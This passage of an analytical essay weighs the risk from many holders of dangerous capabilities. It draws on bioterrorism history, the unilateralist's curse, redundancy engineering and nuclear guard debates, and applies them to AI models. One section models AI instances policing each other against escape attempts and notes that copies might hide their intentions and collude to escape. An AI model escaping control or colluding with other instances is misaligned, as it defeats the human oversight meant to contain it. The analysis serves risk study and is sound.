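The quantity *q* combines a person's desire to cause mass harm with the ability to do it. Risk models usually separate the two. *How big are risks from non-state actors?* treats how many actors will be capable of a given harm and how many will be willing as separate questions. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the research organization GovAI, presents a model with six parameters. These run from the number of actors with both resources and intent, through their technical and operational success rates, to the chance of an epidemic and the number of deaths.

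It is tempting to multiply the share of people who are willing by the average person's chance of success. This is correct only if willingness and ability are unrelated. Write *w* for willingness (1 for someone who would try and 0 for everyone else) and *s* for the chance of success if that person tried. Then

average of *ws* = (average of *w*) × (average of *s*) + cov(*w*, *s*)

where the covariance, the last term, is negative if the people who want mass harm tend to be less able to cause it.

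Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one holder in a million is willing and that the average holder would have a 1 percent chance of success. Multiplying these gives the familiar one in a hundred million. But if the willing holders have only a 0.01 percent chance, the true *q* is one in ten billion, and a hundred million holders produce a yearly risk of 1 percent instead of 63. If AI then raised the willing holders to the average and helped nobody else, the risk would return to 63 percent, though only one holder in a million had become more capable. An AI system that helps novices a lot and experts very little may therefore be more dangerous than one that does the reverse.

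There is reason to expect that people able to cause a catastrophe are less likely to want one. Advanced laboratory skill takes years of steady work among colleagues, and people who have done that work usually have something to lose. In *Existential Terrorism*, Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) consider it almost certain that at least a handful of the world's 8 billion people would want to exterminate humanity. But they see the need for a team as a further obstacle, because an individual would currently find this much harder than a group would, and the group's members would generally have to share the aim.

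Few ideologies supply a motive for destroying humanity or its civilization. Kallenborn and Ackerman name three candidates: the belief that a corrupt world must perish before a better one can begin, an extreme environmentalism that would end humanity or its civilization to protect other species, and a strict form of the view that morality is about reducing suffering. They know of no violent group that has openly adopted the third. An AI system that did the work of the specialists such groups lack would make up for the shortage of skill and remove the need to find specialists who share the motive.

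AI would not remove every obstacle to an attack. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates the number of attackers separately from the number of attacks each makes in a year. Experts discussing its ransomware model thought AI could drastically cut the technical work, which takes up most of an attacker's time. But they said the hardest part of joining a ransomware gang is getting accepted, and that LockBit had asked recruits for a deposit of one bitcoin. Some doubted that attackers would want to strike much more often, since this might expose them. These restraints apply to criminals who want to stay in business, and would do little to hold back a person who wants to kill as many people as possible and needs nobody's approval.

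### The record of attempts

Aum Shinrikyo is the closest example of the danger described in the many-holders argument. In March 1995 the cult released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people, according to Kallenborn and Ackerman. According to Bleek in *CNS Issue Brief*, its biological program was the most extensive ever uncovered outside a government, and repeated failures did not deter the cult. Those failures had simple causes. Leitenberg reports that the cult never had a disease-causing strain of anthrax and lacked competent staff. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led a long study of the cult, said in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) that growing bacteria requires a hands-on feel, whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe.

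Al-Qaeda did worse with its anthrax effort in Afghanistan, which Leitenberg calls mildly serious and badly carried out. The group paid a microbiologist to obtain equipment and a dangerous strain, but he failed. The man it chose to do the work itself had experience in routine medical tests and achieved nothing.

In 2015, ISIS became the first non-state group in about 22 years to synthesize a chemical warfare agent, sulfur mustard. ISIS controlled a large city and had a substantial income, but the mustard it made was of poor quality. Private organizations counted 76 alleged chemical attacks in Iraq and Syria up to October 2017, including 17 with mustard. Leitenberg found very few reported casualties and no reported deaths, and suspects the counts are inflated.

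The anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people in the United States, are an exception to the pattern of incompetence. Leitenberg attributes them to a highly trained researcher at the country's leading biodefense laboratory. The sender had the skill that Aum lacked but mailed only small quantities to politicians and the media, so the case is consistent with the idea that more skilled people are less likely to want mass death. It also suggests that screening can fail, since the laboratory presumably trusted its researcher.

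After the Tokyo attack and the letters, several prominent people predicted a mass-casualty attack with such weapons within five or ten years. None had occurred by 2018, when Leitenberg judged the threat from non-state groups to be very low.

Several datasets cover the smaller incidents. *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons* (Tin, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) analyzes 565 events, including plans and threats but excluding purely criminal cases. *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021* covers only chemical attacks, but over a longer period. For biological incidents, *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) draws on a 2015 risk assessment that separates terrorism from ordinary crime.

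| Source | Events counted | Number | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tin and colleagues | Chemical, 1990–2020 | 434 | 965 |
| Tin and colleagues | Biological, 1990–2020 | 123 | 19 |
| *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021* | Chemical terrorism, 1970–2021 | 353 | 44 |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie | Biological terrorism, 1972–2014 | 42 | 5 |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie | Biological crime, 1990–2015 | 24 | 1 |

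The two chemical death tolls differ by a factor of more than twenty, although the periods overlap for three decades. Even for the Tokyo attack, the lower count has 7 deaths where other accounts have 12 or 13. The number of biological attacks is just as unstable, and *From pandemics to preparedness* gives 33 for the years 1970 to 2019. Anyone who calculates a success rate per attempt from these figures is mostly measuring what the compilers chose to call an attempt. They do agree that deaths from biological attacks have been very few. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the blogger Scott Alexander notes that the median death toll among the non-state incidents on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorist attacks is zero. (He also expects small AI-assisted attacks to give warning of larger ones, which is a separate question.)

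### What so few cases can support

The record is good evidence that people who wanted mass death have mostly been unable to cause it. It is much weaker evidence of what would happen if they became able to. Estimating *q* from history would require data from years in which many private individuals held a ruinous capability, and there have probably been no such years.

Even the overall rate of ruinous attacks is poorly known. By the usual 95 percent standard, fifty years without one are compatible with any constant yearly risk up to about 6 percent. The rate of serious attempts is also uncertain. Bleek knows of only two non-state efforts, Aum's and the 2001 letters, to make and spread anthrax or other biological weapons as an aerosol. If such efforts arise at random, a count of two is compatible with an underlying average anywhere from about 0.24 to 7.2 over the same period, a thirtyfold range.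 Kallenborn and Ackerman also point out that failed attempts may not resemble a successful one. The data cannot include an attack that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to record it.

Estimates of the size of the apocalyptic residual are vague and differ by a factor of a thousand or more. Kallenborn and Ackerman say "at least a handful", while Bostrom's suggestion comes to more than 8,000 people. Neither figure is based on a survey or a count.

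It is also unclear whom to count. Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, separates four goals: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilization, starting an apocalyptic war, and causing extinction. Aum's leader wanted such a war. The environmental group RISE wanted to kill nearly everyone and repopulate the Earth with a chosen few. The Finnish activist Pentti Linkola only expressed a wish, saying he would give his life to press a button that killed millions. Counting everyone who has expressed such a wish would make the number far too large, but counting only people who want extinction could make it too small, since someone with a lesser aim might release a disease that spread out of control.

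Another approach extrapolates from death tolls instead of modelling motives. Millett and Snyder-Beattie use a power law for chemical and biological terrorism, in which an attack that kills ten times as many people is about a third as likely. The chance that a given attack kills more than *x* people is *x* to the power −0.5, or about 0.000014 for 5 billion deaths. They assume one attack a year and a one-in-ten chance that so many deaths would lead to extinction, which gives a yearly extinction risk of 1.4 in a million.

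This estimate extrapolates from attacks with at most a few thousand casualties to one with 5 billion deaths, so it is very sensitive to the exponent. It would be about nine times higher with an exponent of −0.4 and about nine times lower with −0.6. An informal survey at an Oxford conference in 2008 produced a median estimate of 2 percent for extinction from an engineered pandemic by 2100. Spread evenly over the years, that is more than a hundred times the power-law figure, although it includes attacks by states. Millett and Snyder-Beattie say their estimates could be wrong by many orders of magnitude, and that historical data leave out the main source of future risk, which is technology that makes advanced weapons easier to build.

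They add that uncertainty is no cause for reassurance. Uncertainty lowered the risk from 63 percent to 43 percent in the earlier illustration, but that example kept the average value of *q* fixed and spread the possibilities around it. When the best guess is very low, uncertainty can raise the average. If the guess is one in ten billion, a 10 percent chance that the truth is one in a hundred million raises the average about elevenfold. The risk rises by the same factor while holders are few enough that it is proportional to *q*.

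### Holders who mean well

The astronomer Martin Rees, whom Kallenborn and Ackerman quote, imagines "millions of independent fingers on the button of a Doomsday machine" and observes that one person's error could be as fatal as madness. The possibility of error raises the estimated risk from each holder, because decent and intelligent people make mistakes far more often than anyone attempts mass murder.

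Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of people who all want what is best for everyone, each of whom can take some action alone. If the action is harmful, it happens if even one of them wrongly judges it safe. With ten actors who each make that mistake 10 percent of the time, independently of one another, the chance that the action happens is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent.

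In their general model, the action has a true value *V*, and each person's estimate of it is *V* plus a random error. If *F*(*x*) is the probability that an error is no larger than *x*, the chance that at least one of *N* people sees a harmful action as beneficial is

1 − *F*(−*V*)ᴺ

People are unlikely to mistake a very harmful action for a good one, so the unilateralist's curse is worst for actions that are only moderately bad. If errors in judgment follow a normal distribution and the harm equals one standard deviation of the error, the chance that at least one of four people judging independently will act is about 50 percent.

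Bostrom and colleagues illustrate the unilateralist's curse with two cases. In 1859, the landowner Thomas Austin imported some rabbits to Australia, reportedly remarking that a few could do little harm. Many others could have introduced rabbits but had not. The descendants of Austin's rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland. In the late 1970s, staff at *The Progressive* magazine worked out and published the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb because they believed that nuclear secrecy was fueling the Cold War. Probably only four governments had known the mechanism, and all had kept it secret.

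The unilateralist's curse affects small, carefully chosen groups too. Ten responsible companies deciding separately whether to publish the weights of similar models would face it even if none of them employed a fanatic. If each had a 10 percent chance of wrongly deciding to publish, and their errors were independent, the chance of at least one mistaken release would be about 65 percent. If they all relied on the same tests and could only be wrong together, it would be 10 percent. Independent judgment is valuable when a group pools its opinions, but it increases the risk when any one member can act alone.

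The remedies differ from those for malice because well-meaning holders will cooperate. Bostrom and colleagues propose three, the first of which is to share evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This is difficult if the information is itself dangerous, and people may still disagree afterward.

The second is for each person to allow for the curse privately. Before acting alone, a person should consider why everyone else with the same power has held back, and should act only if the case still looks good assuming their own estimate is the most optimistic. In one version of the model, the estimated benefit that an agent should require before acting rises from zero for a lone agent to 0.54 standard deviations of the error for two agents and 1 for four. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, an online reply, stresses that the curse is therefore not a flaw of collective action that affects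 every kind of agent. This is true, but allowing for the curse requires people to estimate how many others could act and how reliable they are.

The third remedy is for members to accept the group's decision even when they remain convinced that it is wrong. A majority vote among the ten actors would approve the harmful act only if at least six made the same mistake, which has a probability of about one in 7,000 if their errors are independent. Even letting one arbitrarily chosen member decide, such as the tallest, would reduce the risk to 10 percent. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together. They did so the next year at the Asilomar conference, where participants agreed on guidelines and the pause ended.

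A vote among holders has weaknesses. People who thought a capability too dangerous may never have developed it, leaving a group of voters that leans toward using it. Even if national laws settle the matter within each country, the most permissive government can still decide for the world. Giving every member of a group a veto makes the unilateralist's curse work in reverse, because one mistaken member can then block a beneficial measure, such as a defense. If ten members each independently make that mistake 10 percent of the time, they will block the measure 65 percent of the time.

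The historical record also counts against too much conformity. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much progress came from mavericks whom most of their contemporaries would have stopped. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most people with the same access would presumably have voted against leaking them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* bases its argument on this concession. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have been so deferential that a bias toward acting alone did them good.

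The objection is persuasive for most science and publishing, where a mistake does limited damage and others can correct it. It is much weaker for an irreversible act that could cause ruin. The historical record includes people like Ellsberg, whose actions benefited the world, and people like Austin, whose actions the world survived, but it cannot include a unilateral mistake that left nobody alive to record it.

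## Why redundancy protects against breakdowns and not against attackers

Engineers call a system parallel if it fails only when all its units fail, and series if it fails when any one of them does. Emergency power in a hospital is a parallel system if there are several generators and any one can power the building. A chain is a series system because it breaks when one link breaks. If *n* units each fail independently with probability *q*, a parallel system fails with probability *q*ⁿ. A series system fails with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ, the same formula that gives the risk from many independent holders.

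Suppose ten units each have a 5 percent chance of failing, independently of the others. A system that fails only when all ten units fail has about a one in ten trillion chance of failing, while a system that fails when any one of them fails has a 40 percent chance.

Ten holders of a dangerous capability are a parallel system for keeping it available, say for medical research, because one working holder is enough, but they are a series system for preventing misuse, because one malicious holder is enough to cause it. Following the standard advice to add redundancy therefore makes the capability more reliably available but also makes misuse more likely. An eleventh holder would cut the chance of losing the service from one in ten trillion to one in 200 trillion, an improvement too small to notice, and would raise the chance of misuse from 40 to 43 percent.

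Nuclear planners have long faced the same conflict. *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* reproduces a passage in which the political scientist Scott Sagan describes two demands American leaders made of their nuclear forces. The weapons always had to be usable, even after a catastrophic first strike on the United States, and they could never be set off by accident or without authority. Keeping more weapons in more places makes the first demand easier to meet and the second harder.

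Economists make a similar distinction for goods a community shares. They had usually assumed that the amount of such a good is the sum of what each member contributes. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) pointed out two other possibilities. With a weakest-link good, the smallest contribution sets the amount everyone gets. If each landowner on an island builds one stretch of the sea wall, the island is only as safe from flooding as its lowest stretch allows. With a best-shot good, the largest contribution sets the amount, as when several laboratories look for a vaccine and the whole world uses the best one they find.

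Restraint in using a dangerous capability is a weakest-link good, meaning that the least restrained person determines how well everyone is protected. Adding people to a group can only lower the smallest contribution or leave it unchanged, and can only raise the largest or leave it unchanged. If contributions are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the smallest of ten averages 0.09 and the largest 0.91, while with a hundred contributors the averages are 0.01 and 0.99. A large population of AI developers will therefore tend to include both very careful and very careless ones, and an attacker can use the model with the weakest safeguards.

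### Common causes

The parallel formula multiplies the units' chances of failure, which is valid only if the units fail independently. In 1982, a Boeing 747 flew into volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean and lost all four engines because the ash clogged them. They restarted after the plane descended out of the cloud. According to *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009), the industry had thought losing all four engines so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault.

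Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, analyze such an event as a root cause plus a coupling factor, which is something the units share that exposes them all to the same cause. Here the root cause was the ash, and the coupling factor was the air that the engines took in. Other coupling factors include shared design, software, maintenance staff and location.

The most widely used way to put a number on this is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. Beta (*β*) is the fraction of a unit's failures that come from a shared cause, and the model assumes that a shared cause disables every unit. The chance that all *n* units fail is then approximately

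*βq* + [(1 − *β*)*q*]ⁿ

The second term shrinks rapidly as *n* grows. The first term, *βq*, does not depend on *n*, so adding units cannot bring the total below it.

*Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy* (Jones 2025), a NASA conference paper, puts the typical share of common-cause failures, *β*, at 0.1. At that share, if each unit has a 5 percent chance of failing, two units both fail 0.70 percent of the time, three all fail 0.51 percent of the time, and ten all fail 0.50 percent of the time. The chance that all ten fail is therefore one in 200, whereas it would be one in ten trillion if the failures were independent. This agrees with Jones's advice that going beyond two or three identical units usually adds little.

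Even a very small *β* greatly raises the chance of losing every component. The lecture notes *Common Cause Failures* (2005) give an example of ten components that each fail 1 percent of the time. If only one failure in a hundred has a shared cause, the chance of losing all ten rises from 10⁻²⁰ to about 10⁻⁴. Engineers often have to estimate *β* by judgment. One checklist that Rausand and Lundteigen reproduce gives values from 0.1 percent for the best designs to 30 percent for the worst. For the ten units with a 5 percent failure rate, those values put the minimum chance of losing all ten between one in 20,000 and one in 67.

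Adding units can still reduce the risk that a shared cause disables all of them. Harden (2017), in *How Much Redundancy is too Much Redundancy?*, used nuclear industry data on how often a shared cause disables every unit in groups of different sizes. Larger groups lose all their units less often. Harden applied these rates to communication lines on a spacecraft, assuming a hypothetical failure rate of one in 1,000 for each line. A second line cut the risk of losing every line by 93 percent, to about one in 14,300. Eight lines cut it to one in 233,000. If the lines had failed independently, the risk with eight would have been one in a trillion trillion.

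### Copies of one model

A company that runs an AI model on a thousand servers is well protected against broken hardware. It has no such protection against a flaw in the trained parameters, which are the same on every server. For flaws of this kind, *β* is close to one. Harden's slow improvement would not apply either, because copies of a file are identical, whereas physical lines differ a little in wear and position, so some may survive a shared shock.

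The European rocket Ariane 5 failed this way on its first flight in 1996. Its guidance software produced a number too large for the computer to handle, and the computer shut down. The backup, an identical computer running the same software, failed in the same way within milliseconds. The rocket veered off course and broke up 39 seconds after launch.

Taking a vote among copies of an AI model has the same weakness. Downer traces redundancy in complex systems to a 1956 paper by the mathematician John von Neumann, who proposed giving the same data to several identical machines and accepting the majority's answer. This works against random faults, such as a burnt-out vacuum tube in one machine. A vote could likewise correct an occasional random error by one copy, but the copies will tend to share any error that comes from their training.

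Using models from different developers should help. Downer reports that experiments with this approach, which engineers call design diversity, found it safer than using identical units but less safe than full independence would be. Designers with similar training and specifications tend to produce similar designs. Even very different designs may share assumptions about normal conditions, so a 20-pound swan is a problem for any engine designed with 4-pound birds in mind. AI developers also use overlapping data and methods, so it would be surprising if their models failed independently. How far they depart from independence has to be measured, and a general *β* from the nuclear industry would be a poor substitute.

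Shared causes of failure reduce the risk of misuse. With *β* at 0.1, the chance that at least one of the ten units fails is 37 percent, compared with 40 percent if failures were independent. If every failure were shared, it would be 5 percent. Diversity makes it less likely that all models fail together, but more likely that an attacker can find one whose safeguards fail. Diversity is therefore useful among the models a society relies on, but it is no reason to increase the number of models that can help someone make a weapon.

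An attacker can also create a common cause of failure deliberately. The ash cloud happened to reach all four engines at once, but someone who learns to defeat one copy of a model can try the same method on all the others that afternoon. The nuclear security expert Matthew Bunn explains in a footnote to *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004) that security is harder than safety because intelligent attackers may come up with a plan the designers never considered, whereas safety engineers protect against natural hazards and human error.

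### Damage, choice and repair

Redundancy also depends on a failed unit stopping without damaging anything else. In 1989 the tail engine of a DC-10 airliner exploded. The two remaining engines gave the plane enough thrust, but shrapnel had cut all three of its hydraulic systems, and the crew lost normal control. Adding an engine therefore provides spare thrust but also raises the chance that an engine will explode.

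Downer gives a deliberately extreme example. Each engine has a one-in-ten chance of failing during a flight, one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the plane, and the plane can fly on a single engine. The chance of a crash, either from an explosion or from losing every engine, is then 2.8 percent with two engines and 3.9 percent with four. Using much more realistic figures, Boeing also concluded that extra engines would make its 777 less safe, and gave it two.

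The same calculation applies to holders. Let *c* be the share of failures that destroy everything instead of just removing one unit. The total risk is

1 − (1 − *cq*)ⁿ + [(1 − *c*)*q*]ⁿ

where the first part is the risk of a destructive failure and the last term is the risk that every unit merely stops working. As an illustration, let *q* be 5 percent and *c* one in a thousand. The total risk falls from 5 percent with one unit to about 0.02 percent with four, which is the best number. It then rises, and with a thousand units it is back to 4.9 percent. Even a tiny share of destructive failures can make a few units much safer than either one or a thousand.

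This illustration overstates the benefit of redundancy, because it counts losing the service as equally bad as destruction. Losing access to every AI model would be harmful, but people could recover. If only the destructive failures threaten ruin, each added unit makes ruin more likely, unless the other units can prevent the destruction or having few holders is itself dangerous.

Another difference is that attackers seek out the weakest unit, whereas breakdowns are not aimed at any particular one. Suppose ten laboratories store a dangerous virus. Nine of them stop 99 percent of thieves and the tenth stops only half. A thief who chose a laboratory at random would succeed 5.9 percent of the time, but one who knew about the tenth would go there and succeed half the time. Adding ninety laboratories as secure as the first nine would reduce the random thief's chance to 1.5 percent but leave the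 informed thief's at 50 percent, so average security is a poor guide to the risk from attackers who can choose their target.

Finally, redundancy depends on repair. A backup that has broken without anyone noticing provides no protection, so somebody has to inspect it. Suppose each of two parallel units fails at a rate *λ* and engineers inspect them at intervals of *τ*, repairing whatever they find. Rausand and Lundteigen give the average chance that neither works when needed as approximately

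[(1 − *β*)*λτ*]² / 3 + *βλτ* / 2

Inspecting and repairing twice as often cuts the risk from independent faults by three quarters, but the risk from shared faults by only half.

None of this carries over well to published AI models. A developer that finds a flaw in an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but holders who want the flaw can keep the old one. Repairing an engine doesn't change the weather it faces, whereas an attacker who finds one route closed will look for another. Repair also can't help after ruin, which is irreversible by definition.

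### How many guards?

The clearest debate about redundancy against attackers concerned guards at nuclear sites. After September 11, 2001, many experts told Congress that the United States needed more of them. Sagan (2004) gave the main warning against this in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, arguing that adding guards could reduce security. His argument has three parts, and Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints long passages of it.

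The first is common-mode error, Sagan's term for a common-cause failure. Each new guard might be working for the attackers, and one such insider could defeat the whole force. The second is shirking. Guards, unlike spare engines, know they have colleagues and may relax because they expect someone else to act. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects that shirking contributed to the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft. More than 100 reviewers had examined the spacecraft without noticing that some switches were apparently upside down.

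Sagan's third mechanism is overcompensation, in which people take more risks because they believe a backup will protect them. He applies it to the space shuttle *Challenger*. The night before the launch in January 1986, managers at the company that made the booster rockets first supported a delay because of the cold. They changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them that each joint had a second rubber seal, or O-ring. The shuttle exploded. This was also a common-cause failure, because the cold had made both seals less resilient. The managers' trust in the second seal had led them to support launching in the cold that disabled it.

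To show how much shirking could weaken protection, Sagan supposed that a single guard is 75 percent effective and that each added guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. With six guards, the site has no protection. Bunn replied that this collapse depends on subtracting a fixed amount. If each added guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, total protection rises well above the peak in Sagan's version and never falls to zero. Bunn also tried a multiplier of 0.95, and a version in which a lone guard is only 10 percent effective but each new guard, up to the tenth, makes the others 20 percent better.

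Calculating the chance that at least one guard stops an attack gives these results for the four models:

| Guards | Sagan, subtract 15 points | Bunn, multiply by 0.85 | Bunn, multiply by 0.95 | Bunn, grow then decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 10% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% | 23% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% | 69% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% | 82% |
| 10 | 0% | 85% | over 99% | over 99% |

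No public data showed which column was closest to reality. Bunn thought multiplication more plausible than subtraction, because many sites around the world employ large guard forces, and the people who run them evidently don't believe that protection vanishes with six guards. His argument is reasonable, but it relies on the judgment of the same organizations that Sagan accused of fooling themselves.

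Bunn's other arguments are stronger because they identify causes. Some guards at American nuclear plants said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they would be hopelessly outgunned. Guards in a force large enough to win might stay and fight, so adding guards can make each one more effective. An insider also matters less in a large force. If five guards face three attackers and one guard changes sides, the defense is in serious trouble, but a force of twenty would still have a clear advantage.

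Bunn accepted Sagan's general point and added to it. Facilities that expand quickly may overwork their existing guards, cut training or check applicants less carefully, and there was some evidence that American plants were doing all of this. He also objected to measuring effectiveness without specifying the attackers. A force that reliably beats three attackers may lose to ten, so guards who add nothing against a small threat may be essential against a larger one. Bunn recommended collecting data from the mock attacks that the plants already had to hold.

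The two men later studied insiders together. In *Insider Threats* (2017), a panel transcript from Stanford's security studies center (CISAC), Sagan said their exchange had made them realize the subject lacked good empirical work. Another critic, Yellman (2006), complained in *Redundancy in Designs* that an earlier article in the same journal, evidently Sagan's, had overemphasized redundancy's pitfalls.

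The most useful idea in Bunn's reply is the two-person rule, under which nobody may perform a critical task alone. A very small force may not have enough people for it. The United States applies the rule to nuclear weapons, and Russia's nuclear guard forces require three people. This changes the arithmetic, because misuse now takes several bad people instead of one. Suppose, as an illustration, that each of ten people has a 5 percent chance of being absent when needed and a separate 5 percent chance of being a traitor:

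| People who must act together | Chance that too few are present | Chance that there are enough traitors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 trillion | 40% |
| 2 | 1 in 54 billion | 8.6% |
| 3 | 1 in 620 million | 1.2% |
| 5 | 1 in 360,000 | 1 in 16,000 |

With a rule requiring five of the ten, both kinds of failure are rare. The conflict between availability and security nearly disappears because no individual can use the capability alone, so no individual is a holder. The figures assume that traitors do not recruit one another. The greater difficulty for AI is that anyone with a copy of a published model can use it without a second person's consent.

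### A simulation of backfiring security

In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan tests Sagan's three mechanisms with a computer simulation. It begins with eight guards at sites that need ten. Administrators see the shortfall and hire more guards until security seems adequate or the money runs out. With no complications, security rises to the desired level and stays there.

In the version with infiltration, the organization can properly supervise only ten guards, and the chance that a guard is an infiltrator rises steeply once the force exceeds that number. Security improves at first but starts to fall before it reaches the goal. The administrators respond by hiring more guards, which makes supervision worse and lets in more infiltrators, and they stop only when they reach the budget limit.

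Shirking alone wastes money but does not make the system backfire. On the simulation's assumptions, 17 to 18 guards do the work of ten. Shirking does more damage in combination with infiltration, because administrators hire extra guards to make up for it and so bring in more infiltrators. Overcompensation alone does not cause a collapse. Administrators who feel secure open additional risky facilities and hire guards for them, until the force is large enough for infiltration to become a problem. The attackers' initial strength then affects how soon this happens, but not whether it does.

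In the simulation, expanding supervision in step with the guard force brings security to the desired level. Ghaffarzadegan had no field data for the crucial quantities, so the simulation shows what follows from Sagan's ideas but not how common the problem is. Still, the result applies to proposals for more outside scrutiny of AI. Giving a hundred research groups access to a model without safeguards would increase the chance of finding its faults, but if the developer could vet and supervise only ten of them, the other ninety might add more risk than their scrutiny removed.

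### AI systems that police one another

Some advocates of many AI systems expect the systems to restrain one another. *“Redundant” AI alignment*, an essay that models this idea mathematically, describes a hypothetical developer who can make a superhuman AI serve any given person. The developer creates many instances, assigns them to different people, and relies on the others to shut down any instance that goes out of control.

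Each AI has a capability drawn at random and a probability *p* of trying to escape control. The attempt fails if the others' combined strength is greater than the capability of the AI that tries. If *M* of them join forces, their strength is

*a* · *M*⁻ᶜ · (the sum of their capabilities)

and the model assumes that they choose the group that makes this as large as possible. The exponent *c* is the cost of working together. At *c* = 0, they cooperate perfectly. At *c* = 1 or more, cooperation never pays, so only the strongest of them matters. The factor *a* measures how hard it is to catch an escaping AI, and is below one if escaping is easier than catching.

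Without cooperation and with *a* = 1, only the most capable AI can escape. The chance of catastrophe is the chance that it tries, which is *p* regardless of how many other AIs there are. If more capable systems are more likely to try, adding AIs increases the danger, because the most capable AI in a large group tends to be more capable than the most capable AI in a small one. With perfect cooperation, adding AIs nearly always reduces the danger.

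The essay combines these cases by assigning a range of plausible values to each unknown. It gives *p* an average of 5 percent, treats every *c* between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and assumes that escaping is probably easier than catching. While the AIs' capabilities are fairly close together, the chance of catastrophe is at most 15 percent with ten AIs, at 95 percent confidence, and at most 1 percent with 200. But if improvements compound, the gaps between AIs widen. At first, an AI one standard deviation above the middle is 2.7 times as capable as a typical one. In a later scenario, it is about 24 times as capable, and the chance of catastrophe is quite likely to exceed 10 percent even with 200 AIs. The essay therefore recommends redundancy for the early period but predicts that its value will fall, perhaps quickly.

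These results probably overstate how much redundancy protects, because the model treats each AI's decision to escape as independent. The essay explicitly leaves out AIs that conceal their intentions and cooperate to escape, along with related capabilities. Instances of one AI would have the same training and possibly the same hidden flaw. If *p* is 5 percent and half of that comes from a flaw they all share, the chance that they all decide to escape at once is 2.5 percent, leaving none to stop them. This is well above the 1 percent the model gives for 200 AIs, and more copies would not reduce it.

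Human misuse is even harder to guard against. An AI trying to escape has to evade its rivals for as long as they can hunt it, but a person with a contagious germ has to evade them only until releasing it. In the model's terms, *a* would be very small, and the policing AIs would have to find the plot before the attack instead of defeating the attacker afterward.

### Does Taleb's test favor wide access?

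Taleb's argument for splitting large risks into small ones applies to dividing a fixed exposure. Publishing an AI model doesn't divide anything, so the argument doesn't support distributing AI widely. When a bank splits into ten, each new bank has about a tenth of the original's debts, whereas everyone who downloads a model has the whole model. In the earlier example, where harm equals the square of a shock's size, dividing one shock into ten removed 90 percent of the harm. Ten full-sized shocks would instead do ten times as much harm as one.

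An advocate of open models could answer that how much harm a holder can do depends on what everyone else has. A hacking tool might be devastating if only one group had it, but if everyone had it, defenders might use it to fix the vulnerabilities it exploits. The size of each shock would then fall as the number of holders grew, and the argument for small units would apply. This answer depends on the capability, and is much more plausible for attacks on software, which people can repair, than for attacks on human bodies.

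The precautionary principle of Taleb and colleagues covers only harm that is both systemic and fat-tailed, so it can be used to sort AI capabilities. Most fraud with a cloned voice can take no more than the victim's savings, so the principle gives no reason to keep voice cloning from the public. Help with sabotaging a chemical plant could lead to a terrible accident, but only in one place, so it calls for rigorous risk management instead. The principle does apply to help with making a contagious germ, because the germ reproduces and spreads the damage. One model may have all three capabilities, and a decision to publish its weights has to be based on the worst of them.

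Quantity also matters, and Taleb and colleagues would apply the precautionary principle even to nuclear energy if the amounts were large, because some unseen risk might no longer be local. Wide access to a capability with local effects could create the same problem. If a thousand people can each shut down a town's electricity, the result is a series of local outages, unless they can all do it in the same week.

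The paper also favors gradual change from below, because local experience weeds out mistakes before they spread. Supporters of open models can fairly say that thousands of people adapting a model in their own ways resembles this more than a single company's central plan does. But those people all start from one engineered product that reaches the whole world at once. Taleb and colleagues object to this in genetically modified crops, and they use the Irish potato famine to illustrate the danger of growing a single variety. A closed model that everyone uses through one company would be just as much of a monoculture.

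Taleb's framework therefore supports decentralization only in some cases, such as spreading capabilities whose harm stays local and using several unrelated systems for essential services. It opposes creating any capability whose harm could spread to everyone, even if only one trusted company would hold it. It gives less guidance on capabilities that already exist. The advice to cut exposure to correlated risks favors fewer holders, but the warning against new controls counts against enforcing such a limit.

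### Where more units still help

Redundancy remains valuable wherever one success is enough and a failed or stolen unit does little harm, as in detecting an epidemic. If five surveillance programs each have a 60 percent chance of noticing a new disease in its first week, and they miss it independently, the chance that all five miss it is 1 percent. But if they all use the same laboratory test and it cannot recognize the disease, all five will miss it. Downer describes a remedy called functional diversity, in which each unit works from different inputs. Some aircraft, for instance, measure their height by air pressure, radar and satellite. Disease surveillance could similarly combine hospital reports, sewage samples and pharmacy sales.

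Medical capacity works differently because beds, nurses and masks add up to a shared total, as the traditional account of shared goods assumes. Each additional hospital helps a little, whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate, and spare ventilators cannot be used as weapons. Spare capacity does not prevent an attack, but it can reduce the deaths from one and may keep a disaster from becoming ruin. It has to be in more than one place so that a single flood or cyberattack cannot remove it all.

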